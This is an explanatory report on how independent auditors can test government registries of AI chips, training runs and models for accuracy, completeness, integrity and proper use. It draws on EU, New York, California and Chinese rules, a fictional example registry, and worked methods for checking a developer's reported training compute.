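# How outsiders can audit government registries of AI compute and models

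## What government registries of AI chips, training runs and models contain

A government registry of AI is a public agency's record of AI chips, large training runs, or AI models and the companies that develop them. The agency, or registry holder, compiles the record from reports that others must file by law, and it decides who may read those reports. An outside auditor is anyone who checks the registry without answering to the holder, such as a national audit office, a court, an academic researcher or an inspector from another country. As of December 2026, the European Union, New York State and China all have rules requiring reports that go into such records, but the rules differ considerably in what triggers a report and what it must contain.

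### Chips, training runs and models

Developers train AI models on accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training and using AI. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals are so large that laws give them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

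An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that out of each chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. They would take about 290 days to reach the New York threshold of 10^26.

Laws count operations because compute is a rough measure of what a model can do. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) would prefer to sort models by tested capability, but they judged the tests of 2024 inadequate and instead used quantities that a developer can measure: training compute, the amount of training data and the size of the model. They also concede that as training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable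 over time.

Chip entries come from whoever makes, sells, owns or houses the chips. A useful entry gives the chips' type, number and building, ideally with serial numbers. There is good reason to keep this data inside the agency, because it would show a rival or a hostile state where a country's computing power is located. Neither the European nor the New York duty produces an inventory of chips, though the US Chip Security provision concerns chip records.

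The developer, or the cloud company that rented out the hardware, supplies the entry for a training run. The entry records the training compute, the dates and the machines. It can reveal a company's plans, because it can exist before the run has finished or cover a run that never leads to a released product. Agencies therefore have reason to keep these entries confidential too.

Entries about models and their developers are the most public. The developer supplies its name, its address and a contact person, and perhaps the model's name and release date. Much of this is already on a company website or in a commercial register.

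### The registries of December 2026

In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they present "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that they do when their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the text in the Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk or after it becomes known that it will, so the two weeks can start during training. The provider must also send the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition, so an entry about a model is backed by evidence about its training run.

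A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, citing an internal document, that the Commission had de-prioritised its work on the designation criteria. If that is still so, the record depends even more on providers' own notifications.

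The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and must keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property. The Commission's own pages do not make clear whether the list has been published. The page that sets out Article 52 does not link to one. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official answer about the powers that began on 2 August 2026, states that the Commission's AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held compliance talks with them, but it does not mention a public list. A list may still exist, but an outsider who starts from these pages will not find the public part of the registry. Until the Commission points to an official list, a model's absence from an unofficial one is not evidence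 that its provider failed to notify the Commission.

Older models can also lawfully be missing from the records. In its general answers on the Act, the European Commission says the Act applies from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act created New York's registry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, Digital Innovation, Governance,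 Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), holds the registry.

The act applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the New York State Senate's bill text, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Only developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must register. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic reports on their models and report safety incidents, according to the National Law Review.

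Compute decides who must register in New York, yet the list of required contents has no place for a compute figure. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives that list:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and each office in the state;
- its owners, from a 5% stake upwards for a private company (including former owners over five years) and from 50% for a listed one;
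- three contact persons.

DIGIT may ask for more information, but as the statute stands, a developer could file a fully compliant statement without naming any model, training run or chip. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A developer that does not file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The act also bans developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which is probably the heavier sanction.

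DIGIT will also hold material that the public cannot request. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must send summaries, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. The act exempts these reports and summaries from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The act does not cover Empire AI, the state-backed computing consortium, or academic research at accredited New York universities.

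China's registry is older than either. McKernon and colleagues trace it to the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions of 2021. Further provisions in 2022 and 2023 extended the rules to generative AI. As McKernon and colleagues described the rules in 2024, a provider must file within 10 days of publication if its algorithm generates synthetic content, or has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The filing contains basic data such as the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment report. The duty to file does not depend on compute, so it covers a small model with a large audience but may not cover a very large one that is never released. McKernon and colleagues think the registry is mainly meant to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion, whereas New York's concern is catastrophic risk.

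The United States had a federal reporting duty for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If such a model had potential civilian and military uses, its developer had to report ongoing and planned training, protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of safety tests. According to McKernon and colleagues, no model had reached the threshold by September 2024. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, which came closer to a chip record than anything in the European or New York rules. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would cover the following six months. President Trump revoked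 the order on 20 January 2025.

### The proposal for a model registry

McKernon and colleagues thought all of these efforts were too limited and designed a fuller registry for national governments to adopt. They define it as a centralised database of frontier models that contains standard commercial information and facts relevant to safety. Developers would have to file this information before releasing a model to the public.

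Their case for a registry rests largely on comparisons with other industries. Company registration gives courts someone to serve papers on. Food facilities and drug makers register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and chemical suppliers in the EU register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year. AI developers report very little. A registry would let a government see what the leading models can do, where the risks lie and which models a given rule covers. It would also let later laws target particular capabilities or sizes of model. They say that, as a side effect, officials who run a registry have to learn enough about AI to read the filings.

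A model would enter the registry if it used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, was trained on at least 10^14 tokens (fragments of text), or had at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs. For models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, the compute threshold would be 10^23 FLOP. The entry would cover compute, the type and origin of the training data, model size, an outline of the architecture, general information about hardware, security measures, test results and monitoring after release. McKernon and colleagues do not want a licence or mandatory safety standard attached to registration, because they consider the standards immature and expect developers to resist.

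Some of the concessions that McKernon and colleagues make to developers matter for anyone who later tries to check the registry. Developers could group models into families, and a new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the most capable earlier versions by a set margin, for example 20% in size, or came out some years after the first registration. For other new versions, developers would submit only the name. They would confirm or update their entries twice a year. A model that a company uses only internally would never have to appear, because the duty to register begins with public release. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release, but they argue that requiring earlier registration would add cost and make the registry less reliable, since early filings would be less accurate and many experimental models never reach the public.

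The paper acknowledges that developers have reasons to avoid reporting, and that a registry without consequences for noncompliance may be neither accurate nor useful. It therefore proposes fines set as a percentage of turnover, and a duty on business customers to check that a model is registered before they use it. Both measures apply to companies. The government would run the registry itself, with little outsourcing, and keep it "pragmatically confidential". That protects trade secrets and dangerous technical detail, but it also leaves one office holding the data and deciding who sees it. The paper's list of a registry's risks includes leaks of sensitive information, excessive burden and poor compliance, but not capture, in which the registry holder comes to serve a firm, a faction or the government of the day instead of its legal purpose.

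### Auditing the developer and auditing the agency

Almost all the checks that current law provides for are on developers. On 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mondaq reports. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Another asked about safety and security, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Illinois will add independent compliance audits under a law that takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers. New York has founded a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points to a possible limitation, that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

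An audit of the agency examines what it does once a report arrives. If a company misstates its owners in its New York filing, an audit of the company can catch the error. But if the company files correctly and DIGIT leaves it off the published list, the company's own books will look fine. If DIGIT learns of an unregistered developer and does nothing, an auditor of registered companies will never visit that developer. Under the European rules, a model stays off the list when the Commission accepts its provider's argument that it presents no systemic risk. An outsider who looks at the list cannot tell an accepted argument from a missing notification, or judge whether two providers with similar models got similar answers.

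The two audits overlap when an auditor finds a false entry, because the auditor then has to find out whether the company filed it that way or someone changed it afterwards. This usually requires the company's own copy of what it sent.

### A fictional registry and the four properties to test

This section uses a fictional national registry of AI chips, training runs and models as its example, because real registries differ too much from one another and disclose too little. The fictional registry records 2,000,000 accelerators at 150 data centres, an average of about 13,300 per site, and 80 training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

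| Entry in the fictional registry | Who reports | What the agency records | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-centre operators | Type, number, serial numbers and site of the accelerators | The national total |
| Training runs | Developers | Training compute, dates and the data centres used | The number of runs |
| Models and developers | Developers | Names, owners, contacts and release dates | The list of names |

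Accuracy means that the entries are true. Even with everyone registered, the fictional registry would be inaccurate if an operator listed 12,000 H100s at a site that houses 12,000 faster chips, or if a developer reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used three times as much.

A registry is complete if it contains everything the law requires it to contain. Even small gaps can matter. If 1% of the fictional country's accelerators are missing, that is 20,000 chips. If they are H100s running at the 40% assumed earlier, they could carry out an unrecorded 81st run above 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. An auditor has to read the law's exemptions before counting gaps, because a registry with New York's exceptions could be legally complete and still omit a state-backed computing consortium. The two properties also overlap at the threshold. If a developer understates a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 9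 × 10^24, that one false statement also removes the run from the registry.

A registry has integrity if nobody can alter, delete or backdate an entry without leaving a trace. Corrections are welcome as long as the registry keeps the earlier version and the time of the change. Integrity doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an entry may have been false when it was filed. A registry would lack integrity if, for example, a developer in the fictional country registered a training run a month late and an official entered an earlier date to spare the developer a penalty.

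The remaining property is proper use, which means that the holder consults, shares and acts on the registry only as the law allows, and treats like cases alike. An agency could keep all 2,000,000 chip entries true, complete and unaltered and still pass the location of one company's data centres to a competitor. It could also fine one developer for late registration and excuse another whose founder is close to the minister. Neither abuse would change the chip and training-run entries, so an auditor who suspects misuse needs the agency's log of who opened which entry and its file of decisions.

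## Setting the audit questions and getting access to the records

Suppose the agency that keeps the fictional registry announces, "We know of every large training run." An outsider cannot test this claim because it has no date, no threshold for "large", and no rule on whether to count a domestic company's training runs on chips abroad. To turn it into an audit question, the auditor has to specify a population, a date, a tolerance and a confidence level.

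### From a general claim to a statement that can fail

The population is the set of things the claim covers. Here it could be all training runs above 10^25 FLOP that ended in 2026 and used accelerators inside the country. The definition must not refer to the registry, because if the auditor took the 80 registered runs as the population, the test could not find an unregistered one.

Audits are also easier when outsiders can work out who is covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which regulates developers of the largest models, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a developer or model is covered. The law's revenue threshold of $500 million probably meets this criterion better than its compute threshold of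 10^26 operations, because outsiders can trace revenue more easily than training compute.

The auditor should test the registry as it stood on a set date after the filing period has ended. If developers have two weeks to notify, as in the EU, a run that ended on 31 December 2026 can lawfully be missing until mid-January, so the auditor might test the registry as it stood on 31 January 2027.

The tolerance is the number of errors a claim allows. The claim that every run is registered allows none, so a single unregistered run would refute it. A sample cannot confirm this claim, because an unregistered run may lie outside the sample, but a sample can support the weaker claim that no more than three runs are unregistered.

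A confidence level of 95% means that if the registry were worse than the tolerance, the test would expose it at least 95 times in 100. Suppose four runs were missing, so that 84 had taken place. The auditor finds 44 runs through independent sources, and all 44 turn out to be in the registry. The chance of finding 44 runs without hitting any of the four missing ones is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (84 × 83 × 82 × 81) ≈ 0.047.

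That is just under 5%, so the result supports the claim. With 43 runs the chance would be 5.2%, slightly too high. The calculation assumes that the auditor's sources turn up unregistered runs as easily as registered ones. A developer who hides a run from the agency probably hides it from everyone else too, so the real confidence is lower.

| Property | The agency's claim | A statement that can fail, as of 31 January 2027 |
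|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Our chip records are correct." | At least 99% of the 2,000,000 recorded accelerators are of the recorded type and at the recorded site (95% confidence). |
| Completeness | "We know of every large training run." | The registry lacks no more than three of the runs above 10^25 FLOP that ended in 2026 and used accelerators in the country (95% confidence). |
| Integrity | "Nobody has tampered with the record." | All 80 training-run entries match the developers' own copies of their filings or show a dated correction (full check, no exceptions). |
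| Proper use | "Officials consult the registry only as the law allows." | The agency's files hold a lawful reason for every occasion in 2026 on which an official opened a chip entry (full check, no exceptions). |

The right tolerance depends on how much harm an error can do. If officials opened chip entries 50,000 times in 2026, an agency with 500 unlawful look-ups would pass at a 1% tolerance, though just one could reveal a company's sites to a competitor. The last statement in the table therefore allows no exceptions and needs a full check. The 1% tolerance for chips is also generous, because it could hide 20,000 wrong entries. An auditor who worries that the errors are all in one place should add a question about each large site.

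### Published fields, published totals and records requests

Anyone can use the fields an agency publishes to test the accuracy of names and release dates. They can also test the completeness of the list if they already know of a developer or model that should be on it. They can test integrity only if someone saved earlier copies of the page. They can learn little about proper use from published fields, because the agency keeps its reasons internal.

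Developers' own publications can fill some of the gaps. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, but require them to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and to keep the full text for five years. An auditor with stronger powers could compare the two versions if the audit starts within those five years.

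Published totals allow a rough test of completeness. If customs data suggested that the fictional country had imported 2,600,000 accelerators, a registered total of 2,000,000 would need explaining. Totals are a poor test of accuracy because an overcount of 10,000 chips at one site can cancel an undercount of 10,000 at another. Totals of decisions help show whether the registry is being used properly. For example, auditors can compare the number of penalties with the number of late filings.

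SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce anonymised totals of safety incidents every year from 2027. New York's office starts a year later. New York's act lists the officials who receive the office's report but does not require anyone to publish it. The act also does not exempt the report from records requests, so an outsider could ask for a copy.

Outsiders can use freedom-of-information requests to obtain individual documents. They can use filings to check the accuracy of particular entries, and decisions and correspondence to check whether the agency treated similar companies alike. Requests are a weak way to check whether the registry is complete, because outsiders cannot obtain a filing that does not exist. Requests can reveal a changed entry only if the requester has an older copy.

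The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts two kinds of report from the state's freedom-of-information law: reports of safety incidents and reports of risks from internal use. The exemption includes copies that DIGIT passes to other public bodies, but it does not mention the disclosure statement that a developer files to register. An outsider can therefore request that statement, subject to the general exceptions in the freedom-of-information law, and check the owners it lists against company records.

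The New York exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. California's nearly identical clause cites the correct section. A requester could argue that the New York exemption does not cover the summaries, but the argument would probably fail because the act provides a confidential channel for them and restricts who may read them.

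The California Legislature exempted the same two kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act, along with reports from employees who raise safety concerns. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits. The justification in SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, is that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This justification does not mention trade secrets. Neither state's law sets a date after which the reports become public.

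Any EU citizen or resident can request documents from the Commission under a 2001 regulation, which has exceptions including commercial interests and public security. Article 78 of the AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, a law firm's copy of the text from before the July 2026 amendments, the duty binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, legal proceedings, classified information, and inspections and audits under the Act. The protection of trade secrets is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

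Article 78 also lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and requires them to delete it as soon as they no longer need it. An auditor who arrives late may therefore find gaps in the Commission's files that are lawful. Without a log of what officials deleted, when and why, the auditor cannot tell whether they removed a record lawfully or because it was embarrassing.

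### Supervised queries and differential privacy

In a supervised query, the auditor sends a question, the agency runs it on the registry, and the auditor sees the answer but not the records. The auditor could test some aspects of accuracy this way, for example by asking how many runs are listed with more FLOP than their chips could have performed between the listed dates. Counts from the agency's access log can also help test for proper use of the registry.

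Answers can still reveal individual entries. Suppose the auditor asks how many of the 80 training runs in the registry were registered late, and the agency answers 12. The auditor then asks the same question but excludes one company, which has only one run in the registry, and the agency answers 11. The auditor now knows that this company registered its run late.

Differential privacy limits such leaks. The agency adds a random number to every answer, with a spread chosen so that no single entry can change the probability of any answer by more than a set factor. Formally, take two databases D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible answers. The answering method M must satisfy

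P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S],

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. One entry can change a count by at most 1. For a count, the agency can therefore draw the random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/ε.

With ε = 1, the random number lies between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, and no answer is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the company's late filing as without it. The agency might answer 13.4 to the auditor's first question and 12.9 to the second, which reveals little about the company. An answer of 13.4 is accurate enough to settle whether more than five runs were late, but not whether more than 12 were.

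The protection weakens with each answer. Two answers together allow a factor of e^2, or about 7.4, and an auditor who could repeat a question 100 times would average out most of the noise. The agency therefore has to limit the number of queries, and a captured agency could set the limit so low that the audit fails.

Hiding large entries also takes more noise. To conceal whether a data centre with 40,000 accelerators is in the registry, the agency would need noise 40,000 times as wide as it would for a single chip, or about 120,000 chips either way. An auditor looking for 20,000 missing chips could not use an answer that imprecise.

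The larger weakness is that the agency controls both the data and the program, so it could run the queries on a doctored copy of the registry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, which would help with the program. This hardware feature of recent chips lets a developer and an evaluator run code they have both reviewed, using inputs that each keeps private, and learn only the result.

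The auditor could give the program a private list of data centres that it suspects are unregistered. The program would count how many have no match in the registry, without revealing to the agency whom the auditor suspects. The auditor could then test whether the registry is complete without seeing its records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the confidentiality probably does not hold against every state-level attacker, which matters when the registry holder is part of a state. The technique also does not prove that the agency loaded the real registry. To prove that, the agency would have to publish a commitment beforehand, which is a short code that fixes the records without revealing them.

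These tools are still immature. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and privacy-preserving third-party access to data among unsolved problems.

### Full access, site visits and who has a right to them

An auditor with full access can read the entries, the evidence behind them, the access log and the file of decisions. With these, the auditor can test proper use, and can also test integrity if the agency has kept backups and a history of changes. The auditor can test accuracy well, though only against documents. Full access helps less with completeness, because the registry does not show what nobody filed, but the auditor can see whether the agency received a tip about an unregistered run and failed to pursue it.

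A site visit is the only level of access that lets someone compare a chip's registry entry with the chip itself. It tests the accuracy of the entries for that site, but it tests completeness only by revealing unregistered machines in the same building. It adds little evidence about integrity or proper use unless the site is the agency's own office.

National audit offices have the strongest right to full access. The US Government Accountability Office can demand records from federal agencies and go to court if they refuse. The European Court of Auditors can examine records on the premises of EU institutions, and the California State Auditor can read state agencies' confidential files. These offices mostly examine spending and performance, so they would have to fit a registry audit into their work programme, and they may need to hire people who understand training compute. Their right to enter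 an agency does not usually extend to private data centres, where they would need a separate power or the owner's consent.

US federal inspectors general can read essentially all the records of the agency they oversee, but they are part of that agency, which may make them less independent. Parliamentary committees can call officials to testify and, in some countries, compel documents. Ombudsmen normally start from a complaint, so they are suited to checking whether a registry was used properly in a single case, such as when a developer paid a penalty that its competitor avoided.

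Courts can order an agency to produce documents, but only in a case that someone has the right to bring. The RAISE Act does not give private parties a right to sue over violations, so an outsider who thinks a developer has filed false information must persuade DIGIT or the attorney general to act.

Researchers have the weakest position. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to see the model notifications the Commission receives. A registry law could copy the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers work with confidential business data in secure rooms and officials check the results before releasing them.

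The AI laws mostly let the registry holder decide whether other public bodies get access. California's emergency office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and DIGIT may send them to other government bodies at its discretion. Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A captured agency could therefore withhold its records. An auditor needs a right of access that does not depend on the holder's consent, and at present that right has to come from general audit law.

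### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

Governments have good reasons to keep much of a registry from the public. Its entries can reveal a company's plans, and they can show competitors how much the company is spending, thieves where to find valuable hardware, and a hostile state where to aim a cyber-attack or a missile. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. Secrecy can also improve the registry, because companies that fear leaks will file as little as they can. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains Article 78, gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" as the purpose of confidentiality.

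The fictional agency could protect some commercially sensitive records by delaying their publication. It could publish each training-run entry a year after the model's release, since training dates and compute are worth much less to a competitor once the model is on sale. Delay does little to protect chip entries, because a data centre stays at the same address for decades. If a company never releases a model, the entry would never be published unless the law set a latest date for publication.

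Totals protect sites better, if the agency groups the sites carefully. A regional total is safe if the region has 20 data centres, but if it has only one, the total is that site's own figure. Statistics offices commonly withhold any figure to which only a few companies contribute. Even then, an outsider can sometimes recover a withheld regional figure by subtracting the other regions' figures from the national total, so the agency has to withhold a second regional figure as well.

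Using cleared auditors is the strongest reply to the case for secrecy, because most of that case is against publication. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025) distinguishes publication, which can expose a system to copying, from confidential disclosure to a named authority with a legal duty to protect the information. He notes that European courts already use confidentiality rings, in which only listed people may see sensitive evidence. He also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat trade secrets as an automatic ground for withholding information. An authority or a court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests in each case. The judgment concerned a person's right to an explanation of an automated credit score, so it supports an auditor's claim to access only by analogy.

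In Article 78, "strictly necessary" limits what authorities may request. Gauci instead reads it as a limit on disclosure, and he thinks the article favours companies. His complaint that the Act lacks a procedure for disputes over secrecy is more convincing. He would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure environment. He wrote this for regulators examining companies, but the same deadline would work for an auditor examining the Commission.

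Every additional reader is still a risk, and an auditor's laptop holding many companies' data-centre addresses would be a better target than any one company's. Under Mishcon de Reya's text of Article 78, when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read them or any copy. A registry law could let auditors read chip entries under the same conditions.

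Such an auditor may have findings that the public cannot see, so the agency and the auditor should agree before the work starts on what the auditor may publish. This should include each audit question, its population, date, tolerance and confidence level, and whether the registry passed.

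## Checking a recorded training-compute figure

Suppose one of the 80 training runs in the fictional registry has a recorded training compute of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer estimated this figure either from the chips it used or from the size of the model and its training data. An auditor can estimate it the other way and check whether the two results agree.

### Two estimates of the same run

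The hardware estimate is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average.

The model-based estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It applies to a dense transformer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, and a dense one uses every parameter for every token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter costs about 2 operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend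 this formula for most runs.

| Quantity | Fictional run | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | Purchase or rental contracts, the registry's chip entries |
| Time | 60 days | Job logs with start, stop and restart times |
| Peak speed | 10^15 FLOP per second | The chip maker's data sheet, the number format in the training code |
| Utilisation | 40% | Throughput logs, the chips' performance counters |
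| Parameters | 400 billion | The model's configuration file, the size of the saved weights |
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | Data-loading logs, or batch size times training steps |

The hardware estimate is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and the model-based estimate is 9.6 × 10^25. Both exceed the fictional registry's threshold of 10^25, so the run belongs in the registry. But under a law with New York's threshold of 10^26, the model would count as a frontier model only by the hardware estimate, and a developer could honestly report either figure.

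Utilisation is the least certain of the six quantities. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which puts the fictional run between 5.2 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Peak speed depends on the number format, since chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The auditor also has to count parameters and tokens correctly. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these P should include only the active parameters. D should count a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. An auditor who overlooked the repetitions would underestimate its training compute by a factor of 164.

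The hardware estimate for the fictional run is 8% higher than the model-based estimate, and whether the run exceeds the 10^26 threshold depends on why. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. The 40% figure may include this repeated work, which the Commission lets developers leave out. In that case the run is probably below the threshold. However, the model-based formula omits the operations of the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, and these do count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The same proportional increase would raise the fictional run's model-based estimate to about 1.03 × 10^26, above the threshold.

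The two estimates can also agree when the developer's token count is false, because engineers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second, using the same 6 operations per parameter. The fictional run processed 7.7 million tokens a second, which gives a utilisation of 37%. Putting that 37% into the hardware formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations again. The auditor therefore needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' performance counters or a test on similar hardware.

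Outsiders can sometimes roughly check a recorded figure using published facts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say leading models usually take to train.

Earlier work that they cite found that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is too loose for an audit, because a developer could report a third of the compute its records point to and still pass. A factor of two is a better threshold for requesting the underlying logs.

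### The European guidelines and their 30% margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain both formulas. Providers may use any method as long as, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. The Commission expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an auditor should ask for that document first. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

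A reported 9.6 × 10^25 would be acceptable if the true total were between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26, so both estimates of the fictional run would pass. The margin matters more near the European threshold of 10^25. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, in which case its model would be missing from the list of models with systemic risk.

The margin exists partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training ends. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit the hardware, a few days to two weeks before training starts. A recorded figure may therefore be a forecast. If the fictional developer had planned a 50-day run, it would have forecast 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the extra ten days would have taken the actual total past 10^26 FLOP. The auditor should find out when the developer made the estimate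 and whether anyone updated it.

The audit could test the claim that the run's final training compute was within 30% of the recorded figure. Comparing the two estimates can detect a threefold understatement, but it cannot reliably detect one of 40%.

### Operations that are hard to count

The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It excludes safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments whose results the provider discards, and research that only added to staff knowledge.

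The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has a shorter rule, which counts the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model. It includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, and it gives no estimation method or margin of error. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has almost the same wording, so federal law could have the same gaps.

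In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generation takes only about 2 operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass. Suppose the fictional model generates 5 trillion tokens after its main run and trains on 500 billion of them. The training adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the generation adds 4 × 10^24. The model-based total is then 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP without generation and 1.01 × 10^26 with it. New York's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not mention generation separately. The Commission's general rule appears to cover generation, although providers may leave out the compute used to train the scoring model.

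Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. Under the European guidelines, providers should count the compute used to generate it, including any samples they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider keeps the best 10, the provider should count the compute for all 100, but an auditor who sees only the final dataset cannot tell that the other 90 existed. If the provider bought the samples from another company, it may not know how many parameters that company's model has or how many chips it ran on, and the auditor may have little more than an invoice for the number of tokens.

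A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. The Commission lets the provider leave the large model's training out of the small model's total. A distilled model can therefore perform well with a low recorded figure. Erben and colleagues also suggest inferring a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but distillation weakens this check because a surprisingly good score may result from either under-reporting or distillation.

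Later fine-tuning can make an entry out of date. If the fictional model initially used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach New York's threshold once the developer used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. The auditor therefore needs logs of later jobs as well as the original run. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model does not become a frontier developer under New York's definition, which requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, the threshold amount of compute.

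When a developer merges several models into one, the Commission appears to want the training compute of all of them added together. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's method gives 10^26 FLOP and theirs gives 10^25. They admit that a developer could use their method to hide compute, but saw no evidence that developers were doing so.

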